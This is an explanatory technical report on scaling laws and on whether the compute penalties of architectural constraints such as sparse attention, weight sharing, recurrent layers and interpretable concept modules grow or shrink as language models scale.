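# Do the performance costs of architectural constraints shrink or grow as models scale?

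## What a constraint costs and how the cost is measured

An architectural constraint is a limit, built into a neural network's structure, on what the network can compute or how it can store information. Some constraints save money, for example by letting each word draw on only part of the preceding text. Others are meant to make a model easier to understand, for example by sending its predictions through concepts that people can read. Many constraints reduce performance, and researchers usually measure the reduction in small models because large ones are expensive to train. The reduction may be smaller, larger or the same in a large model.

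Tests on small models can make a constraint look less harmful or more harmful than it is at scale. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the Chinese AI developer MiniMax, describes a less computationally demanding form of attention (the mechanism that relates the words of a text to one another). It matched full attention on standard benchmarks but fell clearly behind at larger scale on questions that require several linked steps of reasoning. The opposite happened with the concept module that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues added to a language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). The module breaks each prediction into contributions from some 33,000 named concepts, from unnamed concepts that form during training, and from a remainder. It takes up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of their 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers think the module's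 large share of their smallest models raised those models' losses, which would probably have led anyone testing only at that scale to drop the design.

### Transformers and the ways to constrain them

Nearly all of the evidence concerns transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The original design, from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), had stacks of six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. MiniMax's M2 has 62 layers and vectors of 3,072 numbers.

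In each layer, attention works out how relevant each earlier token is to every token, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those earlier tokens to the token's own vector. A feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Between these steps, normalisation rescales the vectors to keep them in a steady range, because training can become unstable without it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that govern all these calculations.

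A designer can put a constraint at any of these points:

- Sparse attention lets a token draw on only some of the earlier tokens, such as the most recent 4,096.
- A mixture of experts splits the feed-forward network into many smaller ones and sends each token to a few of them, so that M2 has 229.9 billion parameters but uses only 9.8 billion for any one token.
- Weight sharing runs the same layers several times in place of separate ones.
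- Changed normalisation moves, simplifies or removes the rescaling step.
- A concept module makes predictions pass through a layer of concepts with human-readable labels.

Several of these constraints change the amount of arithmetic per token as well as the quality of the model's predictions. A sparse-attention model that predicts slightly worse than its baseline (the same model without the constraint, trained the same way) may also have used less compute to train. A fair comparison therefore has to hold training compute fixed.

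### Loss, compute and the scaling law

A language model is trained to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4 nats. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports losses of 2.17 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 2.02 for the 32-billion version. These correspond to typical probabilities of 11% and 13% on the right token. The larger model has more than four times the parameters and was trained on about as much text, yet its loss is only 0.15 nats lower, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in hardware.

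Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, a common approximation is C ≈ 6ND. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct it. In a mixture of experts, N counts only the parameters that a token uses. The approximation leaves out some of the operations in attention, which increase with the length of the text.

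Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and summarised their losses in one formula, now known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they built with it:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited model size and data because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss due to the model's finite size, and the third is the loss due to the finite amount of training text. These two terms make up the reducible loss. A and B set how large the terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they fall as the model and the data grow. Researchers estimate all five constants by fitting the formula to measured losses, and the constants are less certain than the formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt,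 reconstructed part of the original data, found that the original constants did not describe it well, and obtained a substantially different fit.

A developer with a fixed compute budget could train a small model on a lot of text or a large model on little. The table shows this tradeoff for a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It uses the constants that *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) gives for FineWeb, a public collection of web text (E = 1.838, A = 216.6, α = 0.300, B = 4,964, β = 0.427).

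| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from finite size | Loss from finite data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 billion | 80 billion | 0.656 | 0.109 | 2.603 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.433 | 0.196 | 2.468 |
| 1.8 billion | 11 billion | 0.363 | 0.253 | 2.454 |
| 4 billion | 5 billion | 0.286 | 0.355 | 2.479 |
| 16 billion | 1.25 billion | 0.189 | 0.642 | 2.669 |

As model size increases, loss first falls and then rises, because the smallest models lack capacity and the largest train on too little text. The model with the lowest loss, here about 1.8 billion parameters, is compute-optimal for this budget. Hoffmann and colleagues found the same pattern in real training runs. They trained models of many sizes at each of nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, and tracked how the lowest point moved as the budget rose. The best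 model size and the best amount of text each grew roughly with the square root of compute, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They then tested this prediction on a large run by training Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%.

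Putting the compute-optimal choices back into the formula gives loss as a function of compute alone:

$$L(C) = E + K\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

K combines the other constants. The scaling exponent γ determines how fast the reducible loss falls with compute. With the FineWeb constants, γ is about 0.18, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third.

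The best number of training tokens per parameter can differ between a constrained design and its baseline. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) reports an optimum of about 5 tokens per parameter on FineWeb for a plain transformer, and 7 to 8 for variants that gain layers partway through training. One variant lost its advantage in scaling exponent when it was trained with the plain transformer's settings. A fair comparison therefore has to find the best recipe for each design separately, which multiplies the number of runs. Many finished models are also trained on far more tokens per parameter than would make the best use of training compute, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. Olmo 3 7B, for example, was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, more than 800 per parameter.

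### Three measures of cost

The loss gap is the constrained model's loss minus the baseline's at equal compute. In *Block-Based Double Decoders* (2026), for example, processing a prompt separately from the response gives a loss gap of about 0.2 nats.

The compute penalty is the ratio of the training compute a constrained model needs to the compute the baseline needs to reach the same loss. To calculate it, researchers fit a loss curve for each design, pick a target loss, and compare the compute each design needs to reach it. A penalty of 1 means the constraint requires no extra compute, and a penalty below 1 means it reduces the compute needed. Chen and colleagues used this method to measure the penalty for weight sharing. A model that ran one block of layers twice needed 1.08 times the compute of a model with two separate blocks when budgets were around 10¹⁸ FLOP, and 1.06 times at 10²⁰.

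The benchmark gap is the difference in scores on tasks such as exam questions, programming problems or finding a fact in a long document.

The loss gap and the compute penalty can move in opposite directions as models grow. If a constraint doubles the compute needed at every scale and γ is 0.18, its reducible loss is always about 13% above the baseline's. The baseline's reducible loss shrinks with compute, so the gap shrinks too, from 0.080 nats at 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to 0.024 at a thousand times that compute. Someone who plotted only the loss gap would conclude that the penalty was shrinking, even though the constraint still doubled the compute needed.

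If the loss gap instead stays constant at 0.08 nats, the compute penalty rises from 2.2 at the smaller budget to about 27 at the larger. Near 10²⁵ FLOP, the baseline reaches a loss that the constrained model could not match with any amount of compute. These figures are only illustrative because they extrapolate the FineWeb fit far beyond the scale of the example, but for any curve of this form, a constant loss gap means a compute penalty that grows with scale. A claim that a constraint's cost is "constant" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether it refers to the loss gap or the compute penalty.

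Whether a constraint appears to help or hurt can also depend on the benchmark. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3 7B with recurrent layers, which read a text in order and carry forward a memory of fixed size. The new model reached the baseline's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. At the end of pretraining it scored higher in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and lower in code (17.1 against 19.6), though the code deficit disappeared after a further stage of training.

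Such disagreements probably arise because loss averages over every token of ordinary text, and most tokens depend on the few words just before them. A constraint that damages only the retrieval of distant facts would barely move that average but could still ruin performance on a long-document task. Benchmark scores, however, are noisy and bunch together when a task is very easy or very hard. The compute penalty is the most useful single figure for comparing scales, because it converts directly into hardware and time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the equivalent measure for improvements as a function of compute. The compute penalty still needs to be accompanied by scores on tasks that rely heavily on whatever the constraint limits.

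### Why the answer matters for safety

Two safety-motivated designs could each need 10% more compute than the baseline in a test at 10²⁰ FLOP, and that test alone would not show whether the extra compute grows with scale. If it stays at 10% for one design but doubles with every tenfold increase in compute for the other, the second design would need 320% more at 10²⁵ FLOP, or 4.2 times the baseline's compute. Chen and colleagues describe 10²⁵ FLOP as the budget of a modern pretraining run.

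The difference is easier to judge when the penalties are converted into time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 10% compute penalty sets a developer back by about 25 days and a 4.2-fold penalty by about a year. A company could plausibly accept a 25-day delay on its own in return for a model whose reasoning it can inspect, and a regulator could plausibly ask for it. A company that accepted a year's delay alone would fall behind competitors that left the constraint out, so the design would need either an agreement among developers or a successor with a smaller penalty before anyone trained it at full scale.

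Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good design too early. Merrill and colleagues project that a purely recurrent model, with no attention, needs about 1.2 times the transformer's training data at 1 billion parameters and about 1.7 times less at 70 billion. If the projection is right, there is a crossover between those sizes, a scale at which the better of the two designs changes. The projection could be wrong because it comes from models of at most 1 billion parameters, but a laboratory that tested only small models would have had no reason to try larger ones.

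For concept modules, Madsen and colleagues claim a "small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty". If that is right, readable concepts belong in the same category as the 10% design. Their largest model took 7.6 × 10²² FLOP, so applying the claim to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP means extrapolating by a further factor of about 130.

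## What theory predicts about costs at scale

Extrapolating a compute penalty by a factor of 100 or more in scale requires a reason to expect one curve over another. The compute-optimal scaling law, L(C) = E + K C^(−γ), has three parts that a constraint can change: the irreducible loss E, the coefficient K and the exponent γ. A constraint can also leave all three unchanged and add components of a fixed size. The penalty varies with scale differently in each of these four cases.

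### Four cost curves

Let C be the baseline's training compute and C′ the compute the constrained model needs to reach the same loss. The compute penalty is C′/C. The baseline's reducible loss is R = K C^(−γ).

Suppose the constraint raises K to K′ and changes nothing else. The two losses match when K′C′^(−γ) = K C^(−γ), which gives

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{K'}{K}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

C no longer appears on the right side of the equation, so the penalty is the same at every scale. It can still be large because γ is small, which makes the exponent 1/γ large. The exponents that Merrill and colleagues fitted for their transformer imply a γ of about 0.12. With γ rounded to 0.1, a K that is 10% larger requires 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the compute.

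Now suppose the constraint lowers the exponent from γ to γ′, and that the two loss curves meet at some compute C₀. Then

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{\gamma/\gamma' - 1}$$

and the penalty grows as a power of compute. A drop from 0.10 to 0.09 multiplies it by 1.3 with every tenfold increase. Below C₀ the same formula gives a penalty under 1, so a design that loses at scale can win a small test.

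A constraint that raises the irreducible loss by d produces a loss gap of d at every budget. To match the baseline, the constrained model has to bring its own reducible loss down to R − d, so

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(1 - \frac{d}{R}\right)^{-1/\gamma}$$

If loss falls toward a floor as a power law in compute with exponent γ = 0.1, and an architectural constraint adds a constant 0.05 nats to the loss, the constrained model needs 2.9 times the compute to match an unconstrained baseline that is 0.5 nats above the floor. It needs 6.2 times the compute when the baseline is 0.3 nats above the floor. The multiplier keeps growing as the baseline improves, and once the baseline is within 0.05 nats of the floor, no amount of compute lets the constrained model match it.

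Finally, suppose the constraint adds a module with a fixed number of parameters, M, that doesn't improve the model's predictions. Training then takes 6(N + M)D operations instead of 6ND, so the penalty is 1 + M/N. Compute-optimal models grow roughly with the square root of compute, so the excess, M/N, falls about tenfold for every hundredfold increase in compute. Madsen and colleagues' concept module comes close to this case because it grows much more slowly than the model around it.

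The table compares the four penalties for a baseline with γ = 0.1, a reducible loss of 0.5 nats at 10²⁰ FLOP, and 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Effect of the constraint | Penalty at 10²⁰ FLOP | Penalty at 10²² FLOP | Penalty at 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| K is 10% larger | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| γ is 0.09 (curves meet at 10²⁰ FLOP) | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| E is 0.05 nats higher | 2.9 | 5.6 | 45 |
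| Fixed module of 0.9 billion parameters | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.003 |

A single test at 10²⁰ FLOP would favour the smaller exponent, even though it carries a higher penalty than the larger K at 10²⁵ FLOP. The test also could not distinguish the larger K from the higher E, since both produce a loss gap of 0.05 nats. At 10²² FLOP, the gap from the larger K shrinks to 0.032 nats, while the gap from the higher E stays at 0.05. Telling a penalty of 2.6 from a penalty of 45 therefore requires reliably measuring a difference of 0.018 nats.

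A real constraint may change several parts of the scaling law at once, and the law may not hold over the whole range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes.

### Why a constraint might change only the constants

Merrill and colleagues give a reason to expect constraints to affect K or E but not γ. They start from a 2023 model of learning by Michaud and colleagues, in which predicting text consists of many separate tasks and each token uses exactly one of them. Task frequencies follow a power law, with the k-th most common task having a probability proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A network learns the tasks in order of frequency. Each task takes up c parameters, and the network can learn it only after seeing T tokens that use it.

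A network with N parameters therefore has room for N/c tasks. It still predicts badly on tokens that use rarer tasks, and those tokens make up a share of the text proportional to (N/c)^(−α), so the loss due to finite size falls as N^(−α). The k-th most common task appears T times in roughly T × k^(α+1) tokens of training text, so a network can learn roughly (D/T)^(1/(α+1)) tasks from D tokens, and the loss due to finite data falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Both exponents depend only on how common the tasks are in the text, so the numbers of parameters (c) and examples (T) needed per task affect only the coefficients.

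Merrill and colleagues then suppose that an architecture cannot express some fraction ε of the tasks, meaning that no compact part of the network solves them for every input. The network can still approximate such a task with a large lookup table covering the common cases, which takes more parameters and more examples. If one task in twenty is inexpressible and needs ten times as many parameters, the network needs 45% more parameters at any scale to learn the same tasks. If the lookup table also leaves extra error that no amount of training removes, the irreducible loss rises and the compute penalty grows with scale, even though the exponents have not changed.

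The exponents stay the same because the argument assumes that the tasks a constrained network cannot express are spread randomly through the frequency ranking. If rare tasks are harder for such a network than common ones, as they may well be, a larger model would meet a rising share of tasks it cannot express, and its penalty would grow. Merrill and colleagues caution against relying on the theoretical model's exact coefficients and exponents. The exponents they measured for three architectures are statistically indistinguishable, which fits the theory. However, a recurrent layer that theorists consider less expressive scaled about as well as the more expressive version, which does not obviously fit.

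For mixtures of experts, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, reaches a similar conclusion by proving an upper bound on error. The bound adds three terms:

- an approximation error proportional to N_act^(−2s/q), where N_act is the number of parameters active for each token, s measures how smooth the target function is, and q is the number of dimensions along which the data really vary;
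- an estimation error proportional to N_act/n, where n is the number of training examples;
- a routing term, also divided by n, that grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts.

Choosing N_act to balance approximation error against estimation error gives a total error that falls as n^(−2s/(2s+q)). An ordinary network with N_act parameters has the same rate, so routing changes only the constant. However, this is a worst-case bound that counts every possible way of assigning tokens to experts, and it concerns squared error on smooth functions, which differs from next-token prediction. Real mixtures of experts could scale better than the bound guarantees.

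Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models all have the same scaling exponents: 1/3 for data, 1/3 for model size and 1/6 for compute. They attribute the data exponent to softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. A near-certain prediction requires one score far above the rest. As the network approaches certainty, the training signal weakens, the scores grow more slowly, and the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time. Their scaling formula fits published losses from three model families, Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer. Liu and Gore expect mixtures of experts and looped models to change only the coefficients.

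*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent from two measurements of the text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. With no adjustable parameters, the prediction matched the exponents of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on two collections of text. Both are full-attention transformers, though, so the match gives little information about constrained architectures.

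Even if all these arguments hold, the size of a constant penalty is uncertain because γ is uncertain. A 10% larger K requires 1.7 times the compute if γ is 0.18, the value from the FineWeb fit, 1.8 times if γ is 1/6, and 2.6 times if γ is 0.1.

### When a constraint changes the exponent

A constraint can also improve the exponent if it matches the structure of the data. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, trained networks to predict the last token of sentences from artificial grammars. Each sentence grows as a tree from one hidden symbol, which expands into two, then four, and so on up to 16 tokens. To predict the last token well, a network has to infer the hidden symbols, using only the correlations between that token and groups of tokens elsewhere in the sentence. These correlations are weaker for groups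 further away in the tree.

In one of the grammars tested, with 16 symbols and four expansion rules for each, learning one more level of the tree cuts the remaining reducible loss by a factor of four. The theory predicts that a transformer needs 16 times as much data for each further level, so its reducible loss falls as the square root of the data. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every group of neighbouring tokens, so the rules it learns in one position carry over to all the others. It needs only four times as much data per level, which makes its exponent twice the transformer's. The training runs matched both predictions. A network with local connections but separate weights for each position kept up with the convolutional network for the first two steps, then slowed to the transformer's rate. This suggests that the better exponent comes from weight sharing more than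 from locality.

These conditions favoured the constraint. The convolutional filters were exactly as wide as the grammar's branches, and the transformers had no feed-forward layers. Natural-language sentences, by contrast, vary in tree shape. Sharing weights between positions also differs from running the same layers several times, which Chen and colleagues found to carry a constant-factor penalty. Still, similar effects appear outside language. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on networks that predict the forces between atoms. Building a physical symmetry into those networks changed their scaling exponents for model size, data and compute.

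On ordinary text, Chen and colleagues tested a transformer with an added operation between blocks of layers that rescales the vectors and adds back the output of an early block. This left the number of parameters and the compute unchanged. The modified transformer's advantage over the standard one grew from 1.12 times at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.25 times at 10²⁰. They argue that each layer in a standard transformer adds its result to a running total that grows with depth, so late layers change it very little, and that larger models waste more layers because they have more of them. One weakness is that they estimated the irreducible loss from the standard transformer and used that value for every design, so a variant that lowered the irreducible loss would have appeared to have a better exponent.

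Constraints on attention could plausibly change the exponent, according to Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*. They attribute the slow cube-root learning to attention, which also uses softmax to choose among earlier tokens. In toy models with one softmax in the middle and one at the output, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time whenever either softmax had to make a near-certain choice, and it could fall much faster when neither did. In the Pythia models, the scores inside some attention heads grew at the predicted rate late in training, but the output scores did not. The researchers suggest that a structural limit might speed up learning if it reduced how sharply attention has to focus, though they allow that sharp selection may be unavoidable in language.

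The two sets of results are compatible if a constraint's effect on scaling depends on which parts of learning it affects. A constraint that affects everything a network learns equally would change the constants, while one that mainly affects what larger models use their extra compute for, such as deeper structure, additional layers or rarer tasks, would change the exponent. This is an inference from the theories above, and nobody has tested it across a range of constraints.

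### What formal separations between architectures show

Expressivity theory is instead about whether any setting of the weights lets an architecture solve a task at every input length. A separation is a proof that one architecture can do so and another cannot.

Merrill and colleagues compare attention with recurrent layers on three tasks. State tracking means following a sequence of changes, as in a shell game with five objects. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for arbitrarily long sequences if the problem class NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. TC⁰ contains problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, while NC¹ allows the depth to grow slowly with the input. Recall means looking up one item in a long list. A recurrent model fails at this once the list exceeds its fixed memory. The third task combines the two, and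 a hybrid of attention and recurrence can solve it while neither can alone. Small trained models behaved as predicted. On recall, where guessing gives 50%, the recurrent model scored 83% with 64 items and 68% with 128, while the hybrid made no errors.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) proves a separation that favors full attention. The task is a chain of lookups in which each answer determines the next question. For a chain of length L, a network of L + 1 full-attention layers is enough, but a hybrid with L − 1 full-attention layers fails even if 2^(3L²) recurrent layers follow each one. The paper also shows that one layer of block-sparse attention needs far more capacity than one layer of full attention to find pairs of numbers with a given sum. Hybrids beat full attention at tracking state but can lose to it at chained lookups,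 so expressivity alone does not determine which design is better.

Such theorems can also depend on conditions that are far from practice. The chained-lookup result applies only if the number of attention heads, times their dimension, times the bits of precision is at most n^(2^(−4L−2)), where n is the prompt length. For the shortest chain, L = 2, this limit is n^(1/1024). For a modest model in which the product is 10,000, the theorem applies only to prompts of at least 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens. The theorem also covers only a single pass through the network. A model that writes out intermediate steps can spread the lookups over many passes, and Ye and colleagues cite a proof that even a one-layer transformer can solve the task this way. They state that the practical implications need testing.

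The loss gap on natural text depends on what fraction of tokens need the missing ability and how much worse the constrained model does on them. If 0.5% of tokens need it and the constrained model loses 2 extra nats on each, the gap is 0.01 nats. With γ = 0.1, a gap of that size is equivalent to a 1.2-fold difference in compute when the baseline's reducible loss is 0.5 and a 2.9-fold difference when it is 0.1. The gap could shrink with scale, since larger models have more layers and more room for lookup tables. Some formal limits seem to matter in practice. Merrill and colleagues cite an argument that recall accounts for most of the loss difference between recurrent models and transformers. But proofs don't give the size of the gap, so estimating it requires training runs on real text.

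### Hardness proofs that lost their premise

Another body of theory concerned the price of computing full attention. The standard method compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. Several papers offered proofs that no method could do much better:

- *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves quadratic lower bounds for several forms of attention on worst-case inputs.
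- Gupta, Huang and colleagues, in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, combine such bounds with faster algorithms for special cases.
- *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) extends the bounds to every useful degree of approximation.

All three assume the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), which concerns the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula. Under SETH, no algorithm for this problem stays substantially faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments as the formula's clauses get longer.

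SETH is false, though it was still a standard assumption when *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* appeared in September 2026. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a machine-checked proof, found by its AI, that refutes the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. That hypothesis held that even formulas with three variables per clause take exponential time to solve. Anthropic published a separate refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. SETH implies the weaker hypothesis, so SETH is false too. The proofs that attention needs quadratic time are still valid deductions from SETH, but they no longer support their conclusion. The faster algorithms in the paper by Gupta and colleagues are unaffected because they do not depend on SETH.

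*Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) proves a related result, that no faster alternative to attention can find the most similar pair in a large set of documents, given a conjecture about exact running times. One widely used conjecture of that kind states that finding two perpendicular vectors in a large collection takes roughly quadratic time. It follows from SETH but could be true without it, so it remains open, though it has lost SETH as a major piece of evidence. A lower bound for attention that needs only this conjecture would therefore still rest on an open premise.

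| Result | Assumption | Status after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-depth transformers cannot track state (Merrill and colleagues) | TC⁰ differs from NC¹ | Unaffected |
| Recurrent models cannot recall long lists (Merrill and colleagues) | None beyond a limited memory | Unaffected |
| Full attention beats hybrid and sparse attention on formal tasks (Ye and colleagues) | None; the proofs count the bits that layers can exchange | Unaffected |
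| Attention needs quadratic time (*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, Gupta and colleagues, *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*) | SETH | Premise refuted |
| Faster alternatives fail at document similarity (*Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*) | A conjecture about exact running times | Weakened, or lost if the conjecture is SETH |

The refutation removes the premise behind these papers' arguments that no fast algorithm for attention exists, but it does not supply such an algorithm. The claim that any faster form of attention must lose accuracy on some inputs now needs a different basis. If someone found a fast, exact method that worked well on real hardware, developers would have much less reason to use sparse attention.

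## Experiments that scale many architectures side by side

Theory leaves open whether a particular constraint changes the scaling exponent or only the constants. Researchers have tried to find out by training several designs at several sizes under one protocol and comparing their scaling curves.

### Ten architectures under one training recipe

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google, 2022) was the first systematic sweep of this kind. It covered more than 100 models of ten architectures, with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. Every model followed the layout of T5, an earlier Google model with one stack of layers that reads the input and another that writes the output. Each trained for 2¹⁹ steps (about 524,000) on C4, a collection of English web text, using the same tokenizer and optimiser, and then for another 100,000 steps on a mixture of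 language-understanding tasks.

The table shows results for the plain transformer and four variants. Each cell gives the loss in nats, then the average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

| Size | Plain transformer | Evolved Transformer | Funnel Transformer | Performer | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 / 56.9 | 2.45 / 57.1 | 2.58 / 49.4 | 2.88 / 48.8 | – |
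| Small | 2.02 / 65.3 | 2.04 / 66.2 | 2.11 / 58.5 | 2.44 / 51.1 | 2.36 / 62.0 |
| Base | 1.75 / 74.0 | 1.79 / 70.5 | 1.83 / 62.9 | 2.23 / 53.4 | 2.28 / 57.2 |
| Large | 1.61 / 78.3 | 1.62 / 77.1 | 1.69 / 67.1 | 2.16 / 52.4 | 2.20 / 54.1 |
| XL | 1.49 / 81.5 | 1.55 / 78.3 | 1.61 / 68.0 | – | – |

The Performer replaces exact attention with an approximation whose compute grows linearly with text length instead of quadratically. From base to large, its loss fell by 2.7%, against 8.4% for the plain transformer. The loss gap between them widened from 0.41 nats at the tiny size to 0.55 at the large size, although the two designs used nearly the same compute at each size. The compute penalty, interpolated between the plain transformer's sizes, rose faster, from about 2.7 for the small Performer to 4.9 for the base one and 13 for the large one. The large Performer had a higher loss than the small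 transformer, which uses about a ninth of the compute.

ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer. As it grew, its loss improved slightly but its task scores fell. Its score on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, dropped from 77.1 at the small size to 27.3 at the large. This is weak evidence against weight sharing in general, because Tay and colleagues' version also shared weights between the encoder and decoder, which they think may partly explain the poor results. Its parameters also only doubled, from 15 to 34 million, while its arithmetic grew ninefold. Chen and colleagues later found a far smaller and roughly constant penalty for running a block of layers twice.

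The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, mixes attention with convolutions. It was ahead only at the smallest sizes, by 0.02 nats at tiny and by less than a point on SuperGLUE at tiny and small. These leads are so narrow that they could be chance. At XL it was behind by 0.06 nats and 3.2 SuperGLUE points, despite using slightly more compute.

The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text sequence as it passes up the encoder, shows the risk of relying on loss. Its loss gap stayed between 0.08 and 0.12 nats at every size, while its deficit on SuperGLUE grew from 7.5 points at the tiny size to 13.5 at XL. Some of the XL deficit may come from the Funnel model using about a third less compute. Tay and colleagues found similar mismatches in several designs and advise developers to check performance on downstream tasks as well as loss.

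Tay and colleagues summarised each design with the slope of a straight line fitted to its performance against compute. The plain transformer had the steepest slope, 0.54, compared with 0.25 for the Performer and 0.08 for ALBERT. These slopes are not scaling exponents in the Chinchilla sense, because a straight line has no term for irreducible loss. They can also understate the merits of a design that already does well at small sizes. The Switch Transformer, an early mixture of experts, had a slope of only 0.23, even though its large model reached a lower loss than the plain one (1.56 against 1.61) with a third less arithmetic. Its XL model was worse than its large one, with a loss of 1.62, but they say in a footnote that they scaled the XL model poorly and don't consider it representative.

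The shared training recipe makes the comparison easy to interpret but also limits it. All sizes trained for the same number of steps, so the experiments did not include a search for the compute-optimal split between model size and amount of training text at each budget. Designs that needed different training settings did not get them.

### How the LSTM fell behind

In a 2025 study, since revised, Gundlach and colleagues tuned each design's learning rate and trained each model on more text than they expected to be compute-optimal, so that training would not stop short of the best loss. They measure progress by compute-equivalent gain, f, the factor by which an older design needs more compute than a newer one to reach the same loss. If the older design needs compute C, the newer one needs C/f(C). If f is constant, one measurement at any scale is enough, but otherwise each measurement holds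 only for its own scale.

They compared an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a transformer built roughly as in 2017, and a modern transformer with a different activation function, method of encoding token positions, normalisation and learning-rate schedule. LSTMs, the leading type of language model before transformers, are recurrent networks with a fixed-size memory, which makes them heavily constrained by today's standards. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. All the models trained on C4 in passages of 128 tokens.

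The LSTM needed 7.9 times the modern transformer's compute to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times to reach a harder target of about 4.4 nats. The ratio grows because the LSTM's fitted exponent is lower, at 0.067 compared with 0.093 for the modern transformer. By the formula for a lowered exponent, the ratio grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so it rises about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in that compute.

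The two transformers scaled almost identically, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089. If the difference is real, it would raise the older design's penalty by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. Imperfect tuning could produce or hide a difference that small, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the four changes as constant-factor improvements.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested changes to small GPT-style models at two scales. Some changes helped at both, with a combined gain of up to 3.5 times. Others, which the researchers had predicted would help mainly at high compute, hurt the smaller model and matched the baseline in the larger one. Two scales are too few to tell whether those changes would beat the baseline in still larger models.

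The LSTM result is the clearest case in language modelling of a penalty that grows with scale, but it may not apply to every network with a fixed memory. Merrill and colleagues' modern recurrent models, at up to 1 billion parameters, had exponents statistically indistinguishable from the transformer's, so the LSTM's steeper penalty might come from its particular design or training. Gundlach and colleagues found little published guidance on scaling LSTMs and acknowledge that a full search over training settings at every size might improve the exponent. During training, they also traced the LSTM's errors back over only 32 tokens, a standard shortcut that may have limited what it learned about longer passages. However, the result may also understate the penalty, because passages of 128 tokens rarely test memory for distant facts, where a fixed memory should suffer most.

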